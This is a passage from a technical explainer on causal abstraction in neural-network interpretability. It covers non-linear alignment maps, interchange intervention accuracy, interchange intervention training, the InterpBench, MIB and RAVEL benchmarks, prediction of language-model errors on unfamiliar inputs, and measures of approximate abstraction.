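The paper proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second assumption and loses no information, even though a unit that turns every negative number into 0 does lose some. The proof requires activations to be exact real numbers rather than the rounded ones a computer stores. In a small trained network, the researchers compared the states for 1.28 million inputs, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs with the same state. The third assumption can fail in language models, because the final layer may be too small to make every word in the vocabulary the top choice. In practice, though, these models seem able to produce every word.

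### Learning such a map

The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To test whether one can be found, the researchers returned to the equality task, in which a small network determines whether two pairs of objects are alike. They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a search picks the best groups of them. The linear map is a rotation, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, a neural network designed so that its input can always be recovered from its output.

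The identity map generally did worst. With rotations, the scores for checking one or both pairs again fell substantially by the third layer. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, both algorithms scored close to 100% in every layer. The drop therefore shows that a rotation can no longer separate the two checks, which isn't the same as the network losing the information.

The reversible networks also worked on equality networks with random weights, where the most complex map scored over 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. As training progressed, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

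The algorithm that stores only the first object scored near 50% under all three kinds of map, even though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. When the reversible network was trained on 1.28 million swaps, it scored no more than 55% even on those swaps. When it was trained on only 1,000, it scored over 99% on them, so it could memorise the answers to a small set of swaps but not a large one.

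In the equality network's third layer, the closest states with the same results for both pairs were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest states with different results were about 0.015 apart. This suggests that the identity of the first object is preserved only in very small differences between states, which a map of limited capacity can't easily use. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the maps that the theorem guarantees exist. That matches the result for the first-object algorithm, but the reversible network did learn nearly perfect maps for the other two algorithms.

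### Language models that can't do the task

The researchers then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on indirect object identification, the task from the previous section in which a model has to name the person receiving something. The high-level model uses its one variable to record whether the giver's name came first or second, then outputs the other name. There are only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

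Of the four model sizes tested (31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), only the two largest learned the task. Yet before training, with random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100% when the alignment map was a reversible network. Training lowered the score of the two smaller models.

In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, even though the model only began to get the task right around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores later in training. Rotations came close to perfect scores only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

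A model that can't pick the right name isn't carrying out an algorithm for picking it, so a perfect IIA on that model must come from the map. If the copied coordinates held only the value of the variable, a swap between two sentences with the same name order would replace that value with itself, and the model would give its usual answer, which is often wrong. A score of 100% requires the coordinates to hold something more, so that the swap creates a new state even when the variable doesn't change. The label 456 did this in the adding example. An IIA above the model's ordinary accuracy is therefore a warning sign, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that rotations sometimes produce it too.

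The paper describes the map in its proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn a map from limited data, or that a learned map will work on new inputs. The main Pythia experiment tested maps on new sentences that reused the names from training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored 100% and the rotation did reasonably well. Changing the names thus distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the usual test had failed to do. This result covers only one layer of one model, so it doesn't show that new names would always expose a contrived map.

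### The case for linear maps

The paper's title refers to the choice researchers now face. If they allow only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network encodes nonlinearly, but if they allow every map, almost any hypothesis passes. Between these extremes, they have no principled way to decide how much extra accuracy would justify a more complex map.

The argument for linear maps relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. If the hypothesis is right, a rotation can find any variable the network encodes. A rotation also cannot store a table of answers, because the same numbers that describe a subspace determine the result of every swap, and changing them to correct one pair of inputs affects others.

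One reason to expect networks to encode variables linearly is that the next layer can then read them with a weighted sum. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that neuroscientists often use linear maps, for similar reasons, to relate brain activity to computational models. They also list studies that used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar. These results suggest that many variables are encoded linearly, but they can't show that all of them are, because linear maps would have missed the others.

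Small recurrent networks are a clear exception. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences Using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024), in which such networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The networks represented each symbol by a direction and its position by the size of the activation along that direction. As a made-up example, a symbol might add 1 along its direction when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes second, for a total of 1.1 if it comes in both positions. A non-linear map can split this total into 1 and 0.1, but a rotation can't, because both amounts lie along the same direction.

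A linear map can still capture some curved patterns. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, but the circle lies in a plane, which DAS can copy. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable non-linearly. This is some evidence for using linear maps, though few searches could have found such a case.

Requiring the alignment map to be linear rules out the construction in the proof, but it doesn't ensure that the network uses the subspace the map picks out, since the dormant and "parasite" directions in the previous section were also linear.

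### Simpler maps and new inputs

Researchers could instead allow non-linear maps but prefer simple ones, because a small map is less able to compute the answers itself. In the Pythia results, an eight-layer map worked on the 410-million-parameter model even before training, whereas the simplest maps worked only after it. This gives the idea some support, since the complexity a map needs does seem to reflect something about the network. But nobody has a rule for deciding which result to believe if, for example, a rotation scores 90% and a two-layer map scores 97%.

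Researchers who used probes argued about the same problem for years. A powerful probe can compute a value itself from whatever information a layer contains, so its accuracy may reveal little about how the network encodes that value. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reviews several proposed solutions, none of which settled the matter. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) controls for how much a probe can memorise. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) measures the trade-off between accuracy and complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) also accounts for complexity, by measuring how compactly a probe lets one describe the data.

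The theorem implies that, with a powerful enough map, any information present in a layer can be made to control the output. The dispute therefore applies to interventions too. They had seemed to avoid it because they test whether a network uses a value, while a probe tests only whether the value is present.

Another possible restriction is to require that a map work on inputs that were not used to fit it. Geiger, Harding and Icard give a similar reply to the theorem. They count even contrived maps as implementation, because such maps give full control, but they expect a good explanation to predict behaviour in new situations too. They also suggest treating the theorem as a recipe for controlling a network in the terms of any algorithm.

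The untrained Pythia models show that this control may reveal little. The map could make them output the right name, but only because the map had learned to find that name. Geiger, Harding and Icard think the right restriction depends on how a system learns and generalises, and may sometimes have to allow more complex shapes than linear subspaces.

Testing on new inputs doesn't require anyone to decide how heavily to penalize complexity, but it does require them to decide what counts as new. Untrained Pythia models still passed when tested on new sentences with familiar names, but the one that researchers tested on new names failed.

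### Several algorithms for one network

Even when only rotations are allowed, incompatible accounts of the same network can all score 100%. Take a network with three hidden neurons that hold X, Y and Z, and an output that adds them all at once. A researcher can look for X + Y along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, and for the other two sums in the same way. With (2, 3, 4) as the base and (5, 1, 9) as the source, the swaps give:

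| Sum that supposedly comes first | Hidden neurons after the swap | Network's output | Predicted output |
|---|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 2.5, 3.5, 4 | 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Y + Z | 2, 4.5, 5.5 | 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 |
| X + Z | 6, 3, 8 | 17 | 14 + 3 = 17 |

The same happens for every other pair of inputs, so all three algorithms score 100%. Each correctly predicts the effect of changing its own sum, and in that sense all three are true. But the network doesn't compute any of these sums before the others. A perfect score supports a claim about what would happen if X + Y changed, but not that the network adds X and Y first.

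Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem more generally in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, they showed that several algorithms can fit the same network, and that a single algorithm can fit several subspaces of it.

The choice of map can also change which algorithm looks best. In another experiment from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a network received three pairs of objects and had to say whether the middle pair and at least one other pair matched. One algorithm checks the middle pair, then checks whether either of the others matches. A second algorithm checks whether the first two pairs both match and whether the last two both match, then combines the answers with "or". When the map was a rotation, the first algorithm scored higher, especially in later layers, where the second fell towards 50%. When the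 map was a ten-layer reversible network, both were almost perfect nearly everywhere. Even a small reversible network made the second algorithm nearly perfect, while the first never reached 100% in the second layer at any size tested.

Correlated inputs can hide a wrong explanation even without a flexible map. Suppose a network copies each of its two inputs to a separate hidden unit and outputs the first unit's value, and the only input pairs that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model is a chain in which an input sets a middle variable, which sets the output. A researcher correctly pairs the middle variable with the first hidden unit, but pairs the model's input with the network's second input, which has no effect on the output.

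This mistake causes wrong predictions on some inputs but not others. On (0, 0), forcing the middle variable to 1 makes both models output 1, and they also agree without the intervention. But on (1, 0), the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. If the researcher applied the explanation only when the inputs are equal, every prediction would be right, but the explanation would still have the wrong input as the cause.

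Testing a finite set of inputs cannot rule out every mistake of this kind, because for any such set one can construct another network that behaves identically on those inputs and differently on an untested one. To extend an explanation beyond the tested inputs, a researcher has to assume something about the network.

### Deciding what counts as an intervention

Before the theorem appeared, *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) described a similar problem for causal models in general. A causal model predicts the effects of an intervention on a variable, but someone has to decide which actions in the world count as that intervention.

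They illustrate this with a conversation. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A changes as well. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. When he changes B without affecting A, she takes this as proof that she was right. No result could have proved her wrong, because she accepts an action as the right intervention only if it has the effect she predicted.

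Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity is hard to avoid. They consider four reasonable requirements for deciding which actions count as which interventions:

- An action with exactly the effects of some intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different effects.
- Whether an action counts as one intervention doesn't depend on which others the model covers.
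- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies between variables that the model rules out.

Any rule that meets all four conditions is circular, and under a circular rule, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment.

Suppose, for example, that in a model, total cholesterol, the sum of a harmful kind and a protective kind, causes heart disease, and that a diet changes the total without the predicted effect on the heart. Under the circular rule, the diet counts as an intervention on both total cholesterol and heart disease, so the result doesn't refute the model. Under one of the stricter rules that Jørgensen and colleagues consider, the diet counts as an intervention on total cholesterol, and the model fails. The reversed model, in which heart disease causes total cholesterol, also fails under that rule.

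For a neural network, the alignment map determines which changes to the activations count as setting P to 9. DAS adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the predictions, much as Sofia keeps rejecting Omar's actions until one gives the result she expects. The theorem implies that some adjustment will always succeed if the map is unrestricted, so a success provides evidence only if the map is restricted in a way that allows the search to fail.

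Jørgensen and colleagues propose non-circular rules for deciding which actions count as a given intervention. One of these rules accepts only the least complex of the candidate actions. Like the preference for simple alignment maps, it requires someone to choose a measure of complexity. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that an experiment can refute a causal model only relative to some rule about which actions count as interventions, and that scientists usually rely on such a rule without stating it.

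## Checking the tests on known mechanisms and new inputs

Researchers can measure how often interchange tests go wrong by trying them on networks whose algorithm they chose. Ordinary language models don't allow this, because nobody knows in advance which algorithm the models use. Researchers can also check whether an explanation that passed the tests predicts what a network does on unfamiliar inputs.

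The known mechanisms so far have been hand-built networks with a few neurons. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformers. But most of the weights and activations in these transformers are zero, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues point out in *InterpBench* (2024), and none of their features are in superposition. A method that works on such a network may fail on a trained one. The alternative is to train an ordinary network until it implements a chosen algorithm.

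### Training a network to match a causal model

DAS freezes the network and adjusts the alignment. Interchange intervention training (IIT), introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, fixes the alignment and adjusts the network:

1. Choose a high-level model and decide which part of the network will carry each variable.
2. Perform an interchange intervention on both models, as in an ordinary test. The high-level model's output is the target answer.
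3. Adjust the network's weights so that its output moves towards the target. Weights that come before the swapped part receive two corrections, one through the base run and one through the source run.
4. Repeat for many pairs, and keep training the network on the ordinary task as well.

With N(b, s) for the network's output after a swap and H(b, s) for the high-level model's, the added loss is

L_IIT = Σ Loss(N(b, s), H(b, s))

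The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and Loss is usually cross-entropy. If L_IIT reaches zero on every pair, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of one variable at a time. The reverse doesn't hold, since a network can give the right answer after every swap while assigning it a probability below 1.

The paper's smallest example is a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden unit holds 0.45p + 0.05q, the other holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the output is "true" if the two values add up to more than 1. The network gives the correct output for all four inputs. The high-level model has one variable for p and one for q, each paired with a hidden unit.

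With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, copying the first unit should make p true, so the high-level model predicts "true". But the units now hold 0.45 and 0.5, for a total of 0.95, and the network outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so the IIA is 81.25%. A single training step on this swap raises some of the weights and lowers the threshold to 0.95. The same swap then gives a total of 1.08, and all 32 swaps succeed.

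Training can also give a network a structure it wouldn't otherwise learn. In one task, the input is a square of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The test images included digits in positions where those digits never appeared during training, such as a 1, 2 or 3 in the top right.

| Training | Accuracy, training images | Accuracy, test images | IIA, training images | IIA, test images |
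|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.1% | 0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| IIT | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |
| Extra images made by swapping digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |

On the test images, the standard network's interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell sharply from 88.8%, as did its accuracy on the task. The 88.8% alone might have seemed like good evidence that the network reads each digit separately and then selects one. Interchange intervention training (IIT) worked largely because it also copied activations between positions, so the network had to handle a 1 in the top right even though no training image had one there. When IIT left out those swaps, accuracy on the test images was 0.09%.

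The hypothesis that IIT would let BERT solve the sentence task with quantifiers perfectly was nearly right. Accuracy and IIA both came close to 100% when the variable was assigned to layer 6 or later, but accuracy was lower for the earliest layers. Training on extra examples made by exchanging phrases between sentences gave perfect accuracy, but IIA stayed very low. IIT was less successful on a task that required following written directions on a grid, where the best network's IIA was only 8–12% on the two kinds of test that called for new sequences of actions.

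A high IIA after IIT shows that the training worked, but it can't validate IIA as a measure, because the network was trained to score well on it. Validating the measure requires some other check on what the network does.

### Planted circuits in InterpBench

IIT never intervenes on parts of the network that have no high-level variable, so those parts can affect the output in ways that the high-level model leaves out. Suppose the high-level model computes 3x + 2, and a researcher matches this result to a unit that holds the same value. Two other units hold x and −x, and the network's output is the sum of all three. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, copying the matched unit's value from the source run changes the output from 5 to 14, as predicted, and every other such swap succeeds too. But copying the value of the unit that holds x changes the output from 5 to 8, although the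 high-level model implies that this unit has no effect.

Gupta and colleagues therefore developed strict IIT, which also copies activations into the unassigned parts and penalises the network if its answer changes. They trained each network until it scored 100% on both IIA and a strict version of it, which measures the share of swaps in unassigned parts that leave the answer unchanged.

The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Eighty-five implement Tracr programs, and one implements a simplified account of how GPT-2 identifies the recipient in a sentence. Each has a known circuit, which is the set of parts and connections that carry out the algorithm.

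The researchers compared strict IIT with plain IIT on 16 of the programs. All the networks had an IIA of 100%, but in those trained with plain IIT, parts outside the planned circuit often affected the answer. A perfect IIA was therefore compatible with a false claim about which parts of the network mattered. In the strict networks, replacing the activations of such parts with values from another input or with averages had little effect, but replacing them with zeros did change the answer. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable.

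The InterpBench paper then used its benchmark to test five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which intervenes on connections one by one and drops those that have little effect, did best. Edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several intermediate points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the network's parts. An earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found no clear difference between those two methods.

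Some of this ranking may come from how the networks were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until both scores were perfect, and that would hurt methods that rely on gradients. The benchmark *MIB* includes a similar network with a planted circuit and scores methods by AUROC, the chance that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it. Basic attribution patching scored 0.73 there. Directly measuring the effect of swapping each connection scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for a random ranking. *MIB* ran this slow method on fewer examples, and also notes that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when several change together.

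Results from real models can be unstable too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes to the inputs or settings can produce very different circuits.

### The limits of planted mechanisms

InterpBench doesn't test DAS. It assigns its algorithms to whole attention heads and MLP layers, so there is no planted subspace for DAS to find. Gupta and colleagues suggest planting variables in subspaces as a next step. They also left out sparse autoencoders, another way to find variables spread over many neurons, because each network performs only one task and has too few features for a useful test.

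A more basic limit of InterpBench is that each of its networks contains one clean algorithm. In a network that adds with dozens of overlapping heuristics, the two-step model could be right for some inputs and wrong for others, and several incomplete summaries could each score fairly well. InterpBench's networks all match their algorithms on every swap in the validation data, so we can't use them to learn what an IIA of 80% would mean in a network where no short algorithm is exactly right.

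Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on InterpBench's small networks won't give faithful results on large language models. A failure on InterpBench is therefore informative, but a success is much weaker evidence that the method will work on a network full of heuristics.

### Comparing methods on language models

The causal-variable track of *MIB* uses four ordinary language models, whose true mechanisms are unknown: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Not every task uses all four. The track fixes the high-level models and the input pairs, then compares how well different methods find the high-level variables in the language models.

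In two of the five tasks, the language model answers multiple-choice questions about either the colour of an object named in the prompt or school science. The high-level model for these questions first finds the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. The other three tasks are adding two-digit numbers with a carried 1, naming the recipient in a sentence, and recalling facts about cities. The researchers used only inputs that the language model answered correctly.

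The benchmark compares DAS with four other ways of choosing what to copy. The simplest copies the whole state. The second trains a mask that selects individual entries of the state (called neurons in the benchmark). The third applies such a mask to principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The fourth applies one to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. The high-level model is used to train the mask but not the autoencoder.

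The scores below are for Llama-3.1 8B. Each is the average IIA across layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, colour questions | 77% (91%) | 66% (73%) | 58% (65%) | 46% (68%) |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74% (84%) | 69% (82%) | 55% (67%) | 47% (72%) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 88% (99%) | 85% (100%) | 74% (94%) | 68% (100%) |
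| Carried 1 in addition | 54% (65%) | 47% (58%) | 38% (55%) | 35% (45%) |
| Continent of a city | 75% (83%) | 68% (80%) | 64% (72%) | 53% (62%) |

DAS has the best average in every row, and autoencoder features do worse than plain neurons. This suggests that a variable often lies along directions that neither the neurons nor the autoencoder isolates. But DAS also has an advantage, since it builds its directions to produce the answers that the benchmark counts as correct. *MIB* describes DAS's scores as a target for methods without this advantage.

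The perfect scores for the answer letter are weaker evidence than they seem, because once a layer holds the final answer, copying its whole state transfers that answer, as the trivial model predicts. The position variable is a harder test, because the right answer after a swap usually differs from the source's own answer.

Scores for the carried 1 were at chance on Gemma-2, and *MIB* describes the Llama results as only faint signs of success. The models may not have this variable, perhaps because they add with many heuristics, or they may encode it non-linearly. A low score is consistent with either explanation.

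*MIB* doesn't distinguish genuine successes from false ones either. A method that steers the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use would rise in the ranking, just as one that found the real variable would. This matters for the later results in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), where the one team that entered the competition's causal-variable track made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. The maps could have found variables that a rotation misses, but a flexible map can also raise IIA by doing some of the computation itself.

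### Scoring what should change and what should stay the same

A site that has no effect on the network's output still passes every swap that should leave the answer unchanged, so benchmark scores depend heavily on how many swaps should change the answer. *PLOT* (2026) criticises earlier work, including *MIB*, for mixing the two kinds of swaps, and reports results for each separately.

The recipient task shows how large the effect can be. Muratore and Mathis calculated that doing nothing would score an IIA of 100% for the variable that records which name is repeated, because swapping it never changes the expected answer. For the name's position, doing nothing scores 33.3%, a random subspace 40.5%, the whole state 77.2% and DAS 79.0%. *MIB* avoids the problem on this task by comparing how strongly the network and the high-level model favor one name over the other. On that measure, the average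 squared error for position was 2.20 for DAS and 2.45 for the whole state (lower is better).

The RAVEL benchmark, which Huang and colleagues introduced and *MIB* partly reuses, scores each kind of success separately. It covers five types of entity (cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations), each with at least four attributes. The city data has 3,552 cities, 150 prompt templates and six attributes, including country, language and time zone.

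The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The Iso score (for "isolate") is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about a different attribute, averaged over all the other attributes. The final score is the average of the two.

In the earlier example of copying the continent from Tokyo into Paris, Cause measures whether the model now places Paris in Asia, and Iso measures whether its other answers about Paris stay the same. Changing only the continent creates a combination that no real city has, so the swap can reveal whether the model stores the attributes separately.

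RAVEL also tests whether a subspace works beyond the examples used to find it. One version holds out entities and the other holds out prompt templates. The results for Llama2-7B were:

| Method | New entities | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Whole state | 40.5% | 39.5% |

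The benchmark keeps prompts that the model answers correctly, so leaving the model alone would give an Iso score of about 100% and a Cause score near zero, for a total of about 50%. The autoencoder scored slightly below this baseline, and multi-task DAS, which trains on both goals, scored only 10 to 16 points above it. The autoencoder has one handicap in that it reconstructs the original state imperfectly, so using it can disturb the model.

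Averaging also hides where a method fails. For the country attribute, the subspaces that multi-task DAS found in early layers didn't work for new cities, so Cause was low. By layer 8, Cause was fairly high but Iso was only 0.5, and Iso rose to 0.8 by layer 16. So between those layers, a swap could change the country but often changed other facts about the city too.

Barez and colleagues recommend a similar test of specificity alongside interchange tests. They also suggest disabling the proposed part of the network, or keeping it and replacing everything else, and comparing the results with those for random parts of the same size.

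### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

A correct account of how a model solves a task should help predict when it will fail. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They used DAS to find a variable on familiar inputs, then predicted whether the model's answers to altered inputs were right. The alterations kept the task the same but made the model less accurate. For example, replacing the dollar sign in the price-range task with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

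Their main method, counterfactual simulation, needs no examples of wrong answers. It copies the variable's subspace from the unfamiliar input into several familiar ones. In the recipient task, the name the model gives for a new sentence implies a value for the position variable. The researchers copy the position subspace from that sentence into sentences the model has already answered correctly, and check whether the resulting answers fit that value. If most don't, the model probably didn't reach its answer to the new sentence by the usual mechanism, so the method predicts a mistake.

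They compared this with the model's confidence and with a probe trained to recognise right answers from the state at the last token of the prompt. The scores are AUROC, here the chance that a right answer ranks above a wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The confidence column shows the best score from four ways of measuring confidence.

| Task and alteration | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
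|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Recipient, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Withholding knowledge of Harry Potter, longer prompts | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 alterations and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The probe scored 0.822 on familiar recipient sentences but only 0.607 with names from another language, while counterfactual simulation stayed above 0.99. Many internal features correlated with right answers on familiar inputs, but those that still did on new inputs were mostly the ones that affected the answer.

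This is better evidence than another high IIA on familiar inputs, because nobody trained the subspace to detect mistakes, but it is still limited evidence about the mechanism. The test sets contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the method would raise for a model that is right 96% of the time. The method predicts whether an answer is wrong, but not which wrong answer the model will give.

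A summary can also predict mistakes well while leaving most of the computation unexplained. For the exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, the high-level model represented only the multiple-choice format and did not represent how Llama works out an answer in law or algebra. Huang and colleagues present this as an advantage, since a partial summary can be useful.

Subspaces with a higher IIA generally predicted mistakes better, but this relationship no longer held as IIA approached 100%. Some subspaces in early layers had a very high IIA and still predicted poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these early variables easily whether or not its final answer is right. In the price-range task, for instance, a model could read the amount correctly and still compare it with the limits incorrectly. Swapping the amount would then work almost perfectly on familiar inputs without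 revealing anything about the comparison. When two subspaces have a similar IIA, Huang and colleagues recommend choosing the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

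## What an imperfect score does and does not say

Trained networks rarely satisfy the abstraction equation exactly, and the equation doesn't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. Approximate abstraction replaces this yes-or-no condition with a number, such as IIA. However, networks that work in very different ways can have the same IIA.

### Three choices behind one number

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues measure how close the two sides of the equation come to each other. The researcher chooses three things:

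- a similarity function, Sim, which compares two states of the high-level model and returns a number
- a probability distribution, ℙ, which sets how often each intervention occurs in the test
- a statistic, 𝕊, which combines the results into a single figure

The degree of approximation is then

𝕊[Sim(τ(Solve(M_I)), Solve(M\*_ω(I)))], with I drawn from ℙ.

The high-level model counts as an η-approximate abstraction if this figure is above a chosen cutoff η (eta). For interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), Sim is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise, ℙ covers interchange interventions, and 𝕊 is the mean.

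Geiger and colleagues give an example with a detailed model that adds any two whole numbers and a coarse model that adds only multiples of 10. The map τ between them rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. For 21 + 15, the detailed model gives 36, which rounds down to 30, and the coarse model also gives 20 + 10 = 30. For 27 + 15, the detailed model gives 42, which rounds down to 40, but the coarse model still gives 30. The two differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. The same pair of models therefore has an average error of 4.5, a largest error of 10, and an exact agreement rate of 55%.

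### Average and worst-case error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start from the largest error instead of the average. If d measures the distance between two high-level states, their condition is

max d(τ(Solve(M_I)), Solve(M\*_ω(I))) ≤ α,

where the maximum covers every allowed intervention on every input. The high-level model's predictions are then never off by more than α, and α = 0 gives exact abstraction.

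Average and worst-case error can rank summaries differently. In the heuristic network described earlier, the unit paired with P is 1 short when X is above 5, and another unit makes up the difference. Now imagine a second network whose site holds X + Y correctly unless both numbers are 9. In that case the site holds 0 and another unit adds 18 to the output. Both networks always add correctly, but swaps at the two sites give different results:

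| | 1 short when X is above 5 | Wrong only for 9 and 9 |
|---|---|---|
| IIA | 52% | 98% |
| Average error | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Largest error | 1 | 18 |

The summary with the lower IIA is better for someone who can tolerate an error of 1. Also, only the inputs 9 and 9 give P the value 18, so swaps that set P to 18 fail 99% of the time, which the 98% score does not show.

Worst-case error has drawbacks too. With IIA's all-or-nothing comparison, a single failed swap makes the worst-case score 0. A random sample of inputs also can't rule out a larger error on an untested input.

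Beckers and colleagues add that abstractions are often useful because they ignore rare cases. The ideal gas law, for example, may be meant only for gases in equilibrium. Someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to reach that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They therefore define another measure, which averages the error for each high-level intervention over inputs and over the likely ways of carrying it out, then takes the largest of these averages. In the second network above, the largest average would come from the swaps that set P to 18. Another of their measures, for people who only worry about large mistakes, is the probability that the error reaches some threshold.

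### Several ways to score 50%

Suppose a researcher draws the base and source inputs independently from the same distribution and gets an IIA of 50%. At least three different situations could produce this score:

- **Partial coverage:** The high-level model is right for 71% of inputs, and a swap fails whenever either input is outside that set. Both inputs are inside it 0.71 × 0.71 = 50% of the time.
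- **Two groups:** The inputs form two groups of equal size. Swaps within a group always work and swaps between groups always fail. Two random inputs belong to the same group half the time.
- **Scattered failures:** Each swap has an even chance of working, whichever inputs it uses. The result for a particular pair never changes, but nothing about the inputs predicts it.

If coverage is partial, the summary is correct for most inputs. If the inputs fall into two groups, the summary is correct within each group, but the network may encode the variable differently in each. If the failures are scattered, there may be no sizeable set of inputs on which the researcher can trust the summary.

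The heuristic network's inputs fall into two unequal groups. Swaps work when X is at most 5 in both inputs (0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs) or above 5 in both (0.4 × 0.4 = 16%), which gives the 52%. In general, the score is the sum of the squares of each group's share of all inputs, so K equal groups score K × (1/K)² = 1/K. Ten equal groups would score only 10%, even if the high-level model described each of them perfectly.

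These calculations assume that swaps outside the favourable cases always fail. If a share c of those swaps give the predicted answer by chance, the score rises from s to s + (1 − s)c. In a task with two equally likely answers, c might be 50%, so the partial-coverage and two-group networks would both score about 75%.

The first BERT experiments measured the size of the largest set of inputs in which every swap works in both directions. This measure would distinguish the three situations. Out of 1,000 inputs, the set would contain about 710 if coverage is partial and about 500 if there are two groups. If failures are scattered, it would usually contain only 8 or 9, assuming that the two directions succeed independently.

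### Partial scores in trained networks

*Bucketing the Good Apples* describes a real case that resembles the two groups. GPT-2 Small learned to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where each letter stands for a comparison that is true half the time. One site scored about 78% when tested as the carrier of the final answer. Swaps there worked well within the group of inputs where "A and B" was true and within the group where it was false, but much less well between the groups.

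A site that held only C would have an expected score of 81%, close to the 78% observed. "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs, so two random inputs agree on it 62.5% of the time. Half of the remaining swaps would also give the right answer, because C is true in the source and determines the answer by itself.

The paper also reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, a subspace trained to hold the language spoken in a city had an IIA of only 14.3% overall, but about 98% within groups made up mostly of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. Swapping the subspace between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as English, so a subspace with no effect would also pass. The 98% therefore doesn't show that the subspace holds the language, even for those cities.

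Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found partial scores for addition. They trained GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, X, Y and Z, without mistakes, then used DAS to look for each number, each sum of two numbers and the total. Up to layer 4, they could find X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, they could find only the total. In between, every variable except the total had a partial score. X + Y scored higher than the other two-number sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can combine X and Y before it reaches Z.

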